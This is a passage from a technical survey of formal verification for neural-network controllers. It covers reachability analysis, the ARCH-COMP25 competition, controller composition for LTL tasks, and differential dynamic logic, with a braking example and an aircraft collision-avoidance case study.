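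The same idea could confirm the next visit to a charger, although the experiment covers only safety. If the conditions of a Büchi ranking function B hold for more than B(s)/η steps from the current state s, the system must visit an accepting state within those steps. However, no finite lookahead can confirm that the visits continue forever.

### Reachability over a fixed time

Reachability tools work without a certificate by enclosing all the states that a loop can reach after one step, two steps and so on. For the halving loop, the sets are [0, 0.5], [0, 0.25], [0, 0.125] and [0, 0.0625], which proves that every robot reaches the charging area within four steps.

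The exact sets are usually too complicated to compute, so the tools enclose them in simpler shapes, and the errors can accumulate. For example, suppose a loop turns a square by 45 degrees at each step and a tool encloses the result in an upright square. The side grows by a factor of √2 at each step, so after ten steps the enclosure is 32 times as wide as the true set. Better shapes slow this growth, but a negative result may still be caused by the enclosure rather than the controller.

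*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a friendly competition between tools for neural-network control systems. Five tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax, JuliaReach and NNV) competed on 12 benchmarks. The hardware and benchmarks were the same as the year before, and CORA and NNV were slightly faster on some of the benchmarks. Results on the single pendulum and attitude control benchmarks differed between tools because immrax used a different abstraction of the problem. The way a tool models a benchmark can therefore affect the verdict for the same controller.

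A fixed-time result sometimes extends to infinite runs. In the halving loop, every robot is within 0.1 of the charger at step 4 and is also back in the initial set [0, 1]. The same argument therefore applies to every later block of four steps, which proves GF a. A loop that does not return to its initial set needs another argument.

### Automata and reachability for several controllers

A complex task may be easier to learn as several simple ones. Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022), in *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, assume that a system has several controllers, each trained to steer it towards one region. They look for a sequence of these controllers that satisfies an LTL formula from every initial state. The formula must be co-safe, meaning that a finite part of the trajectory is enough to prove that it holds. "Visit region 1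 and then region 2" is co-safe, but no finite part of a trajectory can prove "visit region 1 infinitely often".

Their algorithm translates the formula into a deterministic automaton on finite words and searches for a path to its final state. For each automaton move, it selects a controller that steers the system towards a suitable region and uses a reachability tool to check that all trajectories arrive there safely. The set of states on arrival becomes the initial set for the next move. In one example, the algorithm proves that using one controller for three steps and another for two completes the task.

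The drone in the experiments has six state variables, and each controller has two hidden layers of 30 neurons. The method assumes that the plant dynamics are linear, though they may vary over time. It can miss a sequence that works, because the enclosures may be too large and because the algorithm does not try every combination, such as using another controller briefly to reach a better starting point. As with certificates, a failed search does not prove that the task is impossible.

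### Differential dynamic logic

In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) prove safety over unbounded time using differential dynamic logic, a logic for proving properties of systems that combine discrete decisions with differential equations. They start with a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are safe in each state, and a proof that any controller following the rule stays safe forever. They then check that the neural network always chooses an action the envelope permits.

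Suppose a car closes in on the car ahead at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and makes one decision per second. It needs 10 metres if it brakes at once, and 20 metres if it coasts for one second first, because it covers another 10 metres while coasting. An envelope can therefore permit coasting only if the gap exceeds 20 metres. Once someone has proved the envelope safe, it remains to check whether the network chooses a forbidden action in any state with enough room to stop. This check requires one pass through the network and no analysis of the car's motion.

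The braking distance grows with the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues replace the polynomial conditions with piecewise-linear bounds and check any apparent violation against the original polynomials. Their algorithm is complete for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions, so given enough time it either finds a violation or proves that none exists. This is compatible with undecidability because the algorithm analyses only one decision, while the separate proof of the envelope covers the infinite run. A network that breaks the envelope may still be safe, because the envelope may be stricter than necessary.

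The main case study concerns networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. There is one network for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLU neurons. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them for encounters in which the other aircraft flies level. They left out the advisory that reports no conflict:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time (hours) | Regions with violations |
|---|---|---|---|
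| do not climb | safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| do not descend | safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| the six advisories to climb or descend | unsafe | 3.66 to 5.45 each | 5,259 to 49,428 each |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network issues a descend advisory to a pilot who is already climbing, and the two aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. When the other aircraft was also climbing or descending, a partial search found violations even for the two networks that had passed.

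These methods differ in the runs they cover, the sizes tested and the properties they can prove:

| Method | Time covered | Example size | Properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Büchi automata with certificates | infinite | 4 state variables, without a neural controller | LTL and omega-regular |
| Run-time certificate checking | the next 20 seconds | 6 state variables | safety |
| Automata with reachability | until the task ends | 6 state variables, 60 hidden neurons per controller | co-safe LTL |
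| Differential dynamic logic | infinite, including the time between decisions | 3 varying inputs, 270 neurons | safety |

The methods can also be combined. Teuber and colleagues suggest using their network verifier to check neural barrier certificates, since checking them also requires proving nonlinear conditions about a network.
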